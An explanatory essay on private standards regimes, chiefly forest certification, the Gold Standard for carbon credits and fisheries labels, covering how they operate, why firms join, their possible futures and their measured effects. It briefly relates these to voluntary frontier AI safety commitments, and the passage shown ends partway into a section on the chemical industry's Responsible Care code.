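# What becomes of private standards regimes over the long run, and whether voluntary AI safety commitments follow the same paths

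## What is a private standards regime?

A private standards regime is a set of rules written by non-state bodies, with some way of checking or rewarding compliance. Companies, trade associations, environmental groups and committees of engineers write such rules, on matters including logging, chemical handling and the pitch of screw threads. Governments neither pass nor enforce these rules, but some have influenced thousands of firms for decades.

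Forest certification shows how a private standards regime works. In certification, an auditor confirms that a firm or product meets a standard. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a non-profit founded in 1993, runs the first such scheme for forests. Ha (2012), in *Literature Review on Voluntary Social and Environmental Standards and Governance*, reports two accounts of its origin. In one, environmental groups and willing companies built a market instrument after governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. In the other, the sociologist Tim Bartley gives more weight to the boycotts of the 1980s, which led a group of forestry firms to seek their own response. The accounts are compatible, because the boycotts created demand for a credible label and after Rio no public body was about to supply one. The certified area is 171.4 million hectares,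 roughly the size of Alaska, according to FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

### From the forest to the label

Suppose a sawmill buys a spruce log from Forest Service, Northern Ireland's state forestry agency, and the wood ends up as a shelf in a shop.

The rules for growing and felling that tree start with FSC's members. More than 1,200 members in over 90 countries are divided into three chambers, for economic, social and environmental interests. FSC reports that at their General Assembly in Panama City in October 2025, members debated 49 motions, voted on 36 and passed 16. The core text is a set of Principles and Criteria, and national groups add indicators that suit local forests.

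The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) sets standards for forests and leaves the audits to independent certification bodies, which need accreditation from a separate organisation, Assurance Services International (ASI). ASI audits these bodies on site before it accredits them. The forest owner then signs a contract with one of these certifiers, which makes the voluntary rules binding. In SAI Global's *Sector Specific Scheme Requirements*, for instance, the client agrees to conform with all certification requirements and to accept evaluations at set intervals. After inspecting the forest, the certifier writes a report that lists every failure to meet the standard. According to Preferred by Nature's *FSC FM Certification Info Sheet* (2024), the owner has to correct the major failures before the certifier issues a certificate, which lasts five years. Northern Ireland's Forest Service kept its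 certificate after a reassessment in February 2020. According to DAERA, its parent department, Soil Association Certification was due to make surveillance visits over the following four years.

One weakness is that the audited party pays the auditor. Bureau Veritas' *FSC® certification documents and standards* states that Bureau Veritas is funded this way. A certifier known for being strict could lose clients to a more lenient competitor. ASI's oversight is the main check on this.

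Every firm that takes legal ownership of wood from a certified forest needs its own certificate to sell it with an FSC claim. FSC's *Chain of Custody Certification* (2021), which remains in force until FSC replaces it, requires this chain of certified owners to be unbroken. A haulier or warehouse that never owns the wood does not need a certificate.

An auditor therefore checks the sawmill too. The mill must look up its supplier's certificate in FSC's database and check that the delivery papers carry the right claim and code. If other logs could get mixed in, it must keep the certified ones apart by storing them separately, sawing them at different times or marking them. It also records a conversion factor, the share of log volume that comes out as boards. Each year it summarizes its volumes so the auditor can check whether it sold more certified boards than its certified logs could have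 yielded.

Many mills cannot fill their yards with certified logs alone, and for them FSC provides some arithmetic. Say the mill takes in 80 cubic metres of fully certified logs and 20 of "controlled wood", which is uncertified wood that has passed a check for risks such as illegal felling. Half of the volume becomes boards, so it has 50 cubic metres to sell. It can choose among three methods:

- Under the transfer system, the lowest claim among the inputs passes to the whole batch. All 50 cubic metres drop to controlled wood, which the mill may sell under that claim only to other certified firms.
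- Under the percentage system, the mill divides the inputs that count towards the claim (Q<sub>C</sub>) by all forest-based inputs (Q<sub>T</sub>): FSC% = Q<sub>C</sub> / Q<sub>T</sub> × 100 = 80 / 100 × 100 = 80. It may sell all 50 cubic metres as "FSC Mix 80%".
- Under the credit system, the mill books the certified logs into an account, where they are worth 40 cubic metres of boards, and draws the account down as it sells boards as "FSC Mix Credit".

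A board with a credit claim may therefore contain no wood from a certified forest. Its buyer can be sure only that a matching volume of certified wood entered the mill. The scheme allows this because of the economics of sawmilling, and few shoppers are likely to know.

The furniture maker repeats the checks on the boards, makes the shelf and applies a label. The label must match the claim on the maker's sales documents. The shop needs no certificate to sell a finished, labelled shelf, but it needs a promotional licence to advertise the shelf as FSC-certified. The shopper sees the tree logo and, if the scheme works as its founders hoped, prefers that shelf to an unlabelled one.

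All of this relies on paperwork, and each auditor sees mainly one firm's books, so a dishonest seller could invoice more certified wood than it bought. Certifiers and ASI therefore collect samples of transaction data and test fibres to check that the species in a product matches its papers. The risk is real. FSC describes investigations of several high-risk supply chains in 2025 and continuing work to keep Russian timber out of certified products. That year it also launched FSC Trace, a platform for recording transactions from forest to shelf. The May 2026 draft of the next custody standard, FSC's *Chain of Custody Certification* (2026), would make FSC's traceability system compulsory for high-risk materials and optional for others. FSC wants the new rules to take effect on 1 July 2027, according to FSC UK's *Consultation open on revised chain of custody standards* (2026).

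### The five features of NSMD governance

Political scientists call this arrangement non-state market-driven (NSMD) governance. *Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development* (Levin, Cashore and Koppell, 2009) describes five features that distinguish it from other private rule-making.

1. The state does not use its sovereign authority to require anyone to follow the rules.
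2. The regime has institutionalised governance: standing procedures through which a wide range of stakeholders can take part, learn and change the rules.
3. The rules address a social or environmental problem.
4. Support comes from the market, that is, from producers and consumers along the supply chain who weigh the costs and benefits of joining.
5. Someone verifies compliance, and the rules are mandatory for those who have joined.

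The first feature still allows states to take part, as they often do in forest certification. The Forest Service is a state agency, and governments have supported private schemes by preferring certified goods in their own purchasing. But in these cases the state acts as a landowner or a customer, and private forest owners remain free to ignore FSC.

The second feature takes up much of a scheme's time. FSC has held three public consultations on the custody standard described above since late 2024. The fourth and fifth features depend on each other, since buyers have little reason to favour certified products that nobody has checked, and firms have little reason to pay for checks that no buyer values. Levin and colleagues note that the model has spread from forestry to coffee, fisheries, organic food, ecotourism and aquarium species.

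Most private rules do not have all five. *Private regulation, public policy, and the perils of adverse ontological selection* (Grabs, Auld and Cashore, 2020) uses a looser definition of private regulation with three parts: non-governmental actors write the rules, they or third parties monitor and enforce them, and firms that comply get better treatment of some kind. It does not require an open procedure for changing the rules or an outside auditor.

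### Four kinds of private rule

Certification schemes share the field with three other kinds of rule, which differ in how much stands behind them.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Who checks it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification scheme | A standards body, often with members from business and civil society | An outside auditor | The certificate, and with it the label and any customers who need it |
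| Industry code | A trade association or group of firms | The association or the firms themselves, sometimes an outside auditor | Usually criticism from peers; at most, membership |
| Technical standard | An expert committee under a standards organisation | Nobody, unless a buyer, certifier or law asks for proof | Nothing in itself; a rejected order if a contract refers to the standard |
| Company pledge | The company | The company | Reputation |

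Penalties in a certification scheme come in steps. A firm that finds it has shipped goods with a false claim must tell its certifier and its direct customers within five business days, find the cause and fix it. Losing the certificate is worse, because customers further down the supply chain can no longer count the firm's wood towards their own claims.

An industry code is a form of self-regulation, in which organisations regulate their own conduct, alone or as a group. The firms that must punish a breach are the offender's peers, and they also pay dues to the industry association. They can expel the offender, but it then stays in business and is no longer bound by the code.

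Technical standards mostly make things compatible, measurable or comparable. BSI, the British standards organisation, publishes each one only after proposal, drafting, public comment, comment resolution and approval. Technical standards can overlap with certification. For example, ISO 38200, an international standard that BSI publishes, covers chain of custody for wood, as does FSC's own document. A technical standard gains force when another instrument relies on it, as when FSC's *General Requirements for Certification Bodies* (2025) brought the rules for its certifiers fully into line with ISO/IEC 17065, a general standard for organisations that certify products.

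The company pledge is the simplest of the four. A firm announces what it will do, judges for itself whether it has done it, and can rewrite the pledge when circumstances change. Some firms keep their pledges scrupulously, but it is hard for outsiders to tell which ones.

### Why firms join

A certified sawmill pays for audits, trains staff and keeps five years of records. In return, according to Grabs and colleagues, it may get a better reputation, access to markets, better prices and easier financing.

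Price is a weak motive for joining a scheme in its early years. Levin and colleagues, following an earlier framework by Bernstein and Cashore, argue that economic demand at this stage is not enough to draw firms in. The first members tend to be early movers, firms that campaigners have shamed or boycotted, and firms that already meet most of the criteria. Some of that last group would have behaved well anyway, so a scheme does not necessarily deserve credit for its members' good behaviour.

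Market access becomes a stronger incentive as a scheme grows, because the chain of certification must be unbroken. A furniture maker that wants the label has to buy from certified sawmills, which gives its suppliers a reason to get certified, and then their suppliers. In 2025, FSC counted 68,037 chain-of-custody certificates and 1,678 forest management certificates, a ratio of about forty to one. One certificate can cover many sites or a whole group of small owners, so this is not a ratio of firms, but it does suggest that the requirement has spread well beyond forest management.

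Fear of law gives firms two reasons to adopt private standards. Certification can help them comply with existing laws. FSC's custody rules, for example, require certified firms to give the species and country of harvest to customers who need this information under timber legality laws. Firms may also hope that visible restraint will weaken the case for passing a threatened law. This second motive is harder to observe because few firms would admit to it.

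### Why a private body needs legitimacy

A government can fine a sawmill that breaks its forestry law, but the most the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) can do is remove the mill from its certification scheme, which is no penalty to a mill that does not want a certificate. Private rule-makers therefore depend on acceptance in a way that states do not. Bernstein and Cashore (2007), in *Can non‐state global governance be legitimate?*, call this acceptance political legitimacy, meaning that a community accepts "shared rule as appropriate and justified".

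Their argument is partly about what makes a scheme last. A firm may join because it expects the benefits to exceed the costs, which they call a "logic of consequences". They doubt that this alone can explain how firms judge a maturing scheme, and expect a "logic of appropriateness" to matter more as it develops, meaning that members come to follow the rules because they think it right to do so. The difference matters when a decision goes against a member. A firm that joined only for the benefits will probably leave once they no longer cover the costs, while one that accepts the scheme's authority has a reason to stay and argue its case in the assembly. But a scheme has to satisfy several audiences. Environmental groups want strict rules, while most firms want rules that are cheap to follow, and in forestry, industry bodies responded to FSC's strictness by setting up their own schemes.

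Some of the scholars whom Grabs and colleagues review explain private regulation mainly by power within supply chains rather than by legitimacy. On their view, a large retailer that insists on the label compels a small sawmill about as effectively as an inspector would, whatever the mill's owner thinks of the rules. This seems right about the sawmill, but it does not explain why the retailer insists. Part of the reason must be that customers and campaigners believe in the label.

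A company pledge on its own has two of the five features of non-state market-driven (NSMD) governance: no state compels it, and it can serve a social purpose. It lacks the other three. It has no institutionalised governance, because the company alone writes and amends the text. It has no market-based support, because no chain of buyers makes its purchases depend on compliance, as happens with certification. It also has no independent verification that the company has done what it promised. Frontier AI safety commitments, in which developers of the most capable AI models voluntarily promise to assess severe risks and to act when a model reaches set thresholds, start from this position. To become a regime in the stronger sense, they would have to acquire the three missing features.

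## What can become of a private regime over time?

A new regime may have all five features of non-state market-driven (NSMD) governance and still have few members, because most firms in its sector see no reason to join. Bernstein and Cashore describe three phases by which it might come to govern the whole sector: initiation, building wide support, and political legitimacy. Their 2007 article, reprinted in the Munk School of Global Affairs' *Munk Monitor* (2011), draws on more than 230 interviews and 21 country studies, mostly about forestry. They propose the model but do not claim to test it. They deduced what the last phase would look like, since no regime had reached it when they wrote.

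### From a few willing firms to a whole sector

During initiation, the regime mainly attracts firms that already almost meet its rules. Bernstein and Cashore mention Collins Pine, an Oregon forestry company that wanted to stand apart from its heavily criticised competitors, and small cafés that sold Fair Trade coffee to educated customers. Firms with little debt and no stock-market listing also find it easier to join, because they can wait longer for a return. At this stage the regime creates a small community of firms and campaigners who trust one another, but it does little to solve the problem it was set up to address.

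Once the early members show that firms can meet the rules, campaigners treat the rules as a minimum and start to shame and boycott the firms that stay out, though some boycotts come earlier. This pressure moves the regime into its next phase, in which it tries to win over the majority of firms.

Most of these firms would have to change a lot to comply, so the regime comes under pressure to relax its rules. Some early members may not want the regime to grow, because a rare label sets them apart. If everyone involved only weighed costs and benefits, the rival schemes of industry associations should drift further and further from the original.

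Some regimes, by contrast, strengthened outside oversight. The American Forest & Paper Association first gave its Sustainable Forestry Initiative an outside advisory committee. When this failed to satisfy the market, it created an independent board with control over the rules. The Fair Labor Association, which covers clothing factories, introduced compulsory outside audits in response to a rival, the Workers Rights Consortium. Campaigners also changed their views. Most leading environmental groups had opposed certifying plantation timber, but long discussions persuaded activists that fast-growing plantations could reduce demand for timber from elsewhere.

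Bernstein and Cashore take this convergence as a sign that the two sides had begun to share norms. That reading is plausible for the environmental groups but weaker for the trade associations, since an association that copies a rival's board to keep its customers is still acting out of self-interest. Bernstein and Cashore concede that the two motives become hard to separate at this point.

They suggest that, to reach political legitimacy, a regime needs forums where each side can present expert evidence and criticise the other's, and procedures that give weaker participants a reasonable chance of affecting the outcome. They acknowledge that this is circular, because people argue in good faith mainly where they already accept the rules of the forum, and the forum is supposed to produce that acceptance. They hope that gradual learning beforehand will overcome this problem.

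In a regime with political legitimacy, firms and campaigners still fight within the regime but no longer question whether it should govern them. Such a regime would also escape the pressure to relax its rules, because once virtually every firm belongs, it can raise its requirements without putting members at a disadvantage against outsiders.

Nothing guarantees that a regime gets that far. Bernstein and Cashore see three ways out of the support-building phase:

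- Governments regulate the problem, because public attention and competing labels have put pressure on them. The authors thought this unlikely at the global level, where the obstacles to international agreement remained.
- The regime stays stuck. Standards converge and diverge by turns, with pockets of success and confusion among buyers.
- A critical mass of firms and campaigners agrees to abide by the rules, and the regime gains political legitimacy.

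When Levin and colleagues summarised the model two years later, they added that government regulation ends the private regime. That claim is not in the original article, and regulation need not have this effect, since private certifiers of organic food kept working after governments took over the rules.

### Five futures, and a sixth

In 2009 Graeme Auld and co-authors drew up a longer list of what might become of these regimes. As Levin and colleagues report it, there are five futures:

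1. The regime gains full political legitimacy.
2. It remains strong but serves a niche or small market (niche survival).
3. It becomes established as a weak system (weak institutionalisation).
4. Government and private authority combine (a hybrid arrangement).
5. Governments move in to regulate the problem.

This list improves on the three exits because "stuck" covered two very different ways of falling short of legitimacy. One is a strict label on a few products, which leaves most of the sector untouched. The other is a lax label on nearly all products, which reaches most firms but changes little about them.

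A government can regulate by taking control of the private rules, which is state takeover, or by writing its own law from scratch and leaving the private regime to continue alongside it. In the second case, the private regime has to be classified separately.

The list also omits failure. A regime can decline because members leave, compliance lapses, or the organisation closes without any public body taking up its work. The three-phase model already implies this. Bernstein and Cashore write that a programme without support from firms during initiation "will necessarily die", but their exits begin only in the next phase and do not include this outcome.

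Decline is a separate outcome because, unlike the others, it may leave nothing in place. A weak regime still has members, an office and a text that someone could strengthen, and a state takeover leaves a public rule. Omitting decline also distorts estimates of how well private rules work. Researchers looking for regimes to study will find the surviving ones first, and a sample of survivors makes private governance look more durable than it is.

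### Symbiosis and the Gold Standard

Levin and colleagues also add symbiosis to the list of possible futures. In this relationship, a private standard deals with unwanted side effects of an existing public agreement and depends on that agreement for its meaning. They count symbiosis as a separate future, though it is also a kind of hybrid. Their example is the Gold Standard, a certification scheme for projects that reduce greenhouse gas emissions.

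The public agreement was the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. It let a developed country with an emissions target pay for a project in a developing country and count the resulting cut in emissions towards that target. Levin and colleagues describe a hydropower station in Hubei, China, that was expected to replace 57,440 megawatt-hours a year of electricity from thermal plants.

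The number of credits depends on the baseline, which is an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project:

Credits = baseline emissions − project emissions

Suppose a village emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from cooking, and a project hands out better stoves that cut this to 600. The project earns 400 credits. But if the villagers were about to buy such stoves anyway, the true baseline was 600 and the project did not reduce emissions. The buyer of the credits then emits 400 tonnes more than its target allows, and global emissions go up. A reduction that would not have happened without the project is called "additional". Critics complained that the CDM had no adequate definition of the term.

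They also complained that the treaty gave the CDM two purposes, cheap compliance for rich countries and sustainable development for poor ones, but never defined sustainable development. Investors chose the cheapest reductions, and large dams and fossil fuel projects could qualify. A significant share of the credits came from just three countries, Brazil, India and Chile.

Governments could have reopened the treaty to repair this, at the risk of losing what they had already agreed. The conservation group WWF and other organisations built a private standard on top of it instead. According to Offset Guide, they launched the Gold Standard for CDM projects in 2003 after two years of consultation with people from over 40 countries. A project had to satisfy the CDM's Executive Board and also pass three screens:

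1. Project type: is this a kind of project that the Gold Standard accepts?
2. Baseline and additionality: is the estimate of emissions without the project sound, and would the reduction have failed to happen otherwise?
3. Sustainable development: does the project also benefit the place where it stands?

One project that passed provided small solar lanterns in Zambia, which reduced the use of kerosene, and trained local people to build them. Early buyers of Gold Standard credits included the 2006 football World Cup in Germany and the British government, which offset the emissions from its G8 meetings.

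Levin and colleagues saw several advantages in this design. A private body that accepts the public scheme's goals has less to justify than one that starts from nothing. Company directors may also pay more attention to a standard linked to regulation, since boards tend to leave purely voluntary labels to management. Levin and colleagues also warned, in a footnote crediting Cyril Loisel, that a label for the better projects may cast doubt on all the projects without it.

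### How the 2009 expectations turned out

Most importantly, Levin and colleagues expected the Gold Standard's future to depend on the CDM. If governments abolished the CDM, they wrote, the Gold Standard's status would be "ambiguous at best". They also pointed out that nobody had settled the CDM's future after 2012.

The market for CDM credits collapsed. Doshi, in *The UN's Carbon Trading Resurrection*, puts the price at $20 a tonne in 2008, $5 in 2012 and less than $1 in 2013. Doshi is a hostile critic of carbon trading, so these figures deserve some caution. The CDM's formal end took much longer. In November 2025, the UN climate convention published a draft decision telling the Executive Board to stop accrediting and monitoring the CDM's auditors by 31 December 2026 (UNFCCC, 2025). At that month's climate conference, the parties agreed on an end date for the CDM and moved its funds to its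 successor, according to idw, a German science news service.

The Gold Standard grew throughout. It had just over 200 validated projects in September 2008. ANSI's *About Gold Standard* (2015) lists 1,100 projects in over 70 countries, and Gold Standard (2023) counted more than 2,900 in over 100 countries by November 2023. Impact Europe's *Gold Standard* gives a later figure of 3,417. The later counts do not specify validated projects, so the true growth may be smaller than the fifteenfold rise they imply, but they still strongly suggest expansion.

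The Gold Standard survived because it had a second market. Companies and event organisers buy credits voluntarily, with no treaty target to meet, and Offset Guide dates a separate Gold Standard for voluntary projects to 2006. Levin and colleagues therefore overstated the scheme's dependence on the CDM when they wrote, three years later, that it drew its meaning entirely from the CDM. In 2017 the organisation launched Gold Standard for the Global Goals, which UNFCCC's *New Gold Standard for Measuring Sustainable Development and Climate Targets* (2017) ties to the 2015 Paris climate agreement and the UN's development goals.

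Levin and colleagues also expected official recognition to deter competitors, so that the Gold Standard would not face the usual pressure to relax its rules. Green's *Blurred Lines* (2016) found a "veritable explosion" in private offset standards over the preceding 15 years. This counts against the expectation for the carbon market as a whole, but it is not a direct test, because Green counted every kind of private offset standard and the prediction was about rivals for the Gold Standard's place alongside the CDM. Still, once the voluntary market became the main one, recognition under the CDM offered little protection.

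A more hopeful possibility was that developed countries would one day buy only Gold Standard credits to meet their targets. Governments were far from relying on private standards of any kind. Green found that, of 41 states whose climate policies allowed offsets, only Switzerland, the United States and Canada used private rules for legal compliance. (The 41 include the 28 countries then in the European Union, so the total is 14 if the Union counts as one.) The others that used private rules did so in voluntary programmes. Green also found that states with many active campaign groups were the most likely to use private rules, and that a shortage of technical expertise did not explain which states used them. This suggests that a private standard needs advocates inside a country before its government will use it.

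The CDM's successor under the Paris Agreement approved its first credits in February 2026, for a cookstove project in Myanmar. S&P Global (2026) reported that the project received about 40 per cent fewer credits than the CDM had provisionally allowed, because the new scheme calculates them more conservatively. More than 165 CDM projects are moving to the new scheme. The public scheme is now stricter on one of the weaknesses the Gold Standard was meant to fix, which leaves less for a private add-on to correct.

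On the whole, Levin and colleagues described the original arrangement well and were right to worry about the CDM. But they expected too much from official recognition and underrated the Gold Standard's ability to find other customers. They did call the scheme nascent and say its path was hard to predict.

### Five questions for classifying a regime

Labels such as "niche" and "hybrid" are useful only if two people looking at the same regime would choose the same one. Five questions help people choose consistently: who writes the rules, who checks compliance, who punishes breaches, what share of the sector is covered, and how strict the rules are.

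| Outcome | Who writes | Who checks | Who punishes | Share covered | How much asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full political legitimacy | Private body, with all main interests | Outside auditors | Private body | Nearly all | Much, with room to rise |
| Niche survival | Private body | Usually outside auditors | Private body | Small | Much |
| Weak institutionalisation | Private body | Auditors or the members themselves | Private body, if anyone | Large | Little |
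| Decline | Private body, or nobody any longer | Checks lapse | Penalties lapse | Falling towards none | Irrelevant once nobody complies |
| Hybrid arrangement | Private and public bodies divide these three tasks | (as left) | (as left) | Varies | Varies |
| State takeover | Public authority | Officials, or private auditors under them | Public authority | Every firm the law reaches | Whatever the law sets |

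A regime is private, public or mixed depending on who writes the rules, checks compliance and punishes violations. Coverage and strictness distinguish the private outcomes from one another. Identifying symbiosis also requires asking whether the private standard would still make sense if the public scheme disappeared.

The punisher in a regime is whoever supplies the penalty that hurts. For example, a private certifier may withdraw a certificate, but if the law bans the sale of uncertified goods, the state supplies the penalty and the regime is a hybrid.

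The share of forest under certification depends on which schemes and forests are counted. The Forest Stewardship Council, the strictest scheme, certifies about 4 per cent of the world's forest. But Bernstein and Cashore noted in 2007 that most commercial forest land in the United States, Canada and Europe was already under some third-party scheme.

Strictness is the hardest to judge. How much the average firm in the sector would have to change to join is a better measure than how much members had to change, because a demanding regime in its first years attracts firms that need to change very little.

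### One regime across three decades

An answer to these questions holds only for its date. The Gold Standard has moved between categories in little more than twenty years:

| Period | Who writes, checks and punishes | Share covered | How much asked | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000s | The CDM's bodies for basic approval, the Gold Standard for its label | Small | More than the CDM | Symbiosis, with a voluntary branch from 2006 |
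| 2010s | Increasingly the Gold Standard alone, as demand for CDM credits collapses | Larger, but one standard among many | More than the CDM | Between symbiosis and niche survival |
| 2020s | Mainly the Gold Standard | Larger again, probably still a minority | Environmental and development benefits together | Closest to niche survival |

The last classification is a judgement, and one reason to doubt it is that the Gold Standard also has customers with legal obligations. Lazo (2018), a director of the organisation, told the UN's aviation agency that the Gold Standard certified projects for both voluntary and compliance markets. To that extent it remains part of a hybrid. Its coverage is also hard to measure, but can be roughly compared with the CDM's. By 2023 the Gold Standard claimed total reductions of 266 million tonnes. If Doshi's count is right, the CDM had issued more than 1.8 billion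 credits, each worth one tonne, by 2012.

Most of these changes had causes outside the regimes. The Gold Standard kept its original aim of combining emission cuts with local development, while the public scheme it was built on lost its market and then its mandate. A regime can therefore change category when a government or treaty body changes its policy, even if the regime's own rules stay the same.

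## Why do some private regimes stay small, grow weak or collapse?

Most private regimes never reach the last phase of the three-phase model, in which nearly every firm in a sector accepts the rules. A trade-off between strict rules and wide membership explains much of this.

### Strictness against membership

In a hypothetical industry of ten firms, each firm may join a private standard. At full strictness, compliance would cost the cleanest firm 1, the next cleanest 2, and so on up to 10 for the dirtiest. Costs are proportional to strictness, so at half strictness every firm pays half. Membership is worth 3 to each firm, through better prices, easier access to customers or fewer protests. A firm joins if its cost is no more than 3.

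| Strictness | Cost per firm | Firms that join | Strictness × members | Total spent by members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (1) | 1 to 10 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Half (0.5) | 0.5 to 5 | 6 | 3 | 10.5 |
| Quarter (0.25) | 0.25 to 2.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 13.75 |

Strictness times members is a crude measure of what the standard achieves. If strictness is *s* and the benefit of joining is *b*, the firm whose full cost is *i* joins when *s* × *i* ≤ *b*. At most *b* / *s* firms join, so strictness times members cannot exceed *b*, which here is 3. Relaxing the rules brings in members but does not raise the total, and once all ten firms have joined, relaxing them further only lowers it. Achieving more requires a larger benefit. If buyers began to insist on the label and this raised the benefit to 6, six firms would join at full strictness and the total would double.

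The last column adds up what members spend on compliance. By that measure, the laxest standard does best instead, because it reaches the dirty firms that have the most to change. Which measure is better depends on the harm. If every bit of effort does some good, as with most air pollution, a lax rule with many members may be worth more than a strict one with few. If partial effort does almost no good, as when a rare species needs undisturbed forest, only the strict rule helps.

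The example also assumes that someone checks compliance. Without checks, all ten firms could collect the benefit of 3 and spend nothing, however strict the rules were. And it assumes that membership itself has no downside. If joining exposed each firm to a legal risk that offset the benefit of 3, no firm would gain by joining, even if the rules required almost nothing.

### Forests: a strict scheme and a larger rival

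The American paper industry's Sustainable Forestry Initiative was one of several responses to the strict rules of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). In 1999 European forest owners founded what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which approves national schemes, including the American one, rather than setting a single global standard.

PEFC, FSC's rival, reported 296.0 million hectares of certified forest in December 2025 (PEFC, 2025), about 1.7 times FSC's 171.4 million. Almost half of PEFC's area, 145 million hectares, is in Canada and the United States under the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. PEFC covers a little over 7 per cent of the world's forests, according to Wood Central's *More Than 7 Per Cent of the World's Forests Are Now PEFC-Certified*, and FSC covers about 4 per cent.

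The areas certified by FSC and PEFC overlap because some owners hold both certificates. BM Certification's *Double certification FSC and PEFC* puts the overlap at about 95 million hectares in mid-2020. If it were still that large, the two schemes together would cover about 372 million hectares, roughly 9 per cent of the world's forest. The true share could be a few percentage points higher or lower, because both schemes have since suspended their Russian certificates.

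A small certification scheme can lose much of its national coverage when one large owner withdraws. In Germany, FSC covered 10.9 per cent of woodland in 2024, while its rival PEFC covered 79.3 per cent, according to *Indicator* (2025) by Umweltbundesamt, the federal environment agency. FSC's share had dropped by almost 4 percentage points that year, or about a quarter of its coverage. Umweltbundesamt attributes the drop mainly to the state government of Hesse, which withdrew its own forest of over 340,000 hectares from FSC.

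The order reverses further along the supply chain, where FSC has 68,037 chain-of-custody certificates and PEFC has 13,977. These are not counts of firms, but that probably doesn't explain a ratio of nearly five to one. The ratio suggests that landowners prefer PEFC and that the companies selling to shoppers see more value in FSC. If so, FSC survives because its benefit comes from buyers, and its strictness is part of what they are paying for.

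*Organizational Ecology and Organizational Diversity in Global Governance*, by Abbott, Green and Keohane, applies organisational ecology, which studies populations of organisations much as biologists study species, to private regulators. A niche is the set of social, economic and political conditions that can sustain one kind of organisation. A private regulator needs members, money, a reputation among the people affected and a market that recognises its authority. Abbott and colleagues expect the number of private regulators to grow quickly at first, then level off and often fall as they compete for the same resources. FSC and PEFC compete for forest owners but draw much of their support from different groups, which may be why neither has driven the other out.

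Researchers disagree about what such competition does to the rules. *Emerging Private Governance* (Auld 2012) reviews studies of forests, fisheries and coffee. Several found that schemes started or controlled by business set less demanding standards. A study by Christine Overdevest found that public comparison with FSC pushed the industry's forest schemes to raise their standards, while other studies found that competition lowered standards.

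FSC has struggled to maintain one of its more demanding rules, which covers intact forest landscapes (large areas that people have barely disturbed). It tested ways of protecting them in Brazil, Canada, Peru and the Republic of Congo. In 2025, after a motion from its members, the secretariat proposed a new approach. FSC said the old one took too much work to repeat across a whole country. The new approach may turn out to be weaker, or it may only be simpler.

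### What certification has changed in forests

Auld reports that certified firms tend to be large companies that own several stages of production and work where governments already enforce demanding laws. Alarm about tropical deforestation was a major reason forest certification was created, yet only about 8 per cent of FSC's certified area, 13.5 million hectares, is tropical.

There is good evidence that wildlife does better within certified forests. Logging roads let hunters into remote forest, and FSC requires companies to limit the damage. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues, 2024) used camera traps to compare certified and uncertified logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. It found more mammals in the certified ones, with the clearest difference among large and threatened species such as forest elephants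 and gorillas. WCS Congo's *New Study Confirms FSC Certified Forests Help Wildlife Thrive in the Congo* gives a ratio of 2.7 to 1 for animals over 100 kilograms. WCS, a conservation group, supported the research, as did WWF, which has long backed FSC. The comparison cannot fully rule out that the certified concessions had more wildlife to begin with.

The evidence is much weaker for whole countries. In *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection* (2026), Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer combined satellite records of tree-canopy loss from 2013 to 2023 with each country's certified area in the previous year. They controlled for income, wood production and fixed differences between countries, and found no evidence that more certification under either scheme was associated with less forest loss. *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?* found the same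 using a different statistical method and data from 113 countries for 2005 to 2019.

FSC prefers a study by Inoussa Boubacar and Yaya Sissoko, which covered 70 countries from 2000 to 2021. It found that certification helped maintain or increase forest cover, especially in lower-middle-income countries. Part of the disagreement may come from what each team measured. Canopy loss includes a clear-cut even if the owner replants it the next spring, whereas forest cover over two decades includes the regrowth. Taylor and colleagues also accept that losses might have been larger without certification.

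A simpler reason to expect little effect on national totals is that, as Auld notes, forest certification is better suited to reducing damage in forests that companies log than to preventing deforestation. A rancher who burns forest for pasture has no timber to label and is never audited. FSC seems to have improved logging where it operates, but it has little influence on anyone else.

### Fisheries: a niche with more fish in it

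Unilever, then one of the world's largest buyers of frozen fish, and WWF founded the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) in 1997, modelling it on FSC. In the mid-2020s, MSC reported that fisheries in its programme landed a little under a fifth of the world's wild marine catch. That figure includes fisheries under assessment and fisheries with suspended certificates, so the certified share is smaller, though still well above FSC's 4 per cent of forests. MSC's share is larger partly because a few industrial fleets catch enormous volumes of pollock, tuna and herring, and a few supermarket chains buy much of that catch.

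MSC has rivals too. In 2012 the main processors of Alaskan salmon announced that they would leave it for a scheme that Alaska's seafood marketing body had developed. Several came back a few years later, largely because European customers still wanted the MSC label. In the terms of the example, the processors had found a cheaper standard but had underestimated the benefit of the old one.

Researchers disagree about whether the MSC label means that a fish stock is healthy. In *Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers*, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2012) found that 74 per cent of certified fisheries had stocks above the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, against 44 per cent of uncertified ones. In *Evaluation and legal assessment of certified seafood*, Froese and Proelss (2012) applied a stricter definition and classed 31 per cent of the MSC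 stocks with usable data as overfished and still subject to overfishing, but they still thought shoppers did better to buy certified fish. Neither result shows that MSC made the stocks healthy, because fisheries that already have plenty of fish can pass most cheaply.

Members sometimes lose certification over conditions they can't control. North-east Atlantic mackerel lost its certification in 2019, and herring and blue whiting lost theirs at the end of 2020. The surrounding states could not agree on how to divide the catch, and their separate quotas added up to more than scientists advised. The fishing companies wanted their certificates back, but only governments could settle the quotas, and the governments were still arguing years later.

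### Responsible Care: many members, few demands

The American chemical industry took the opposite course from FSC. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, so the code had wide coverage from the start.

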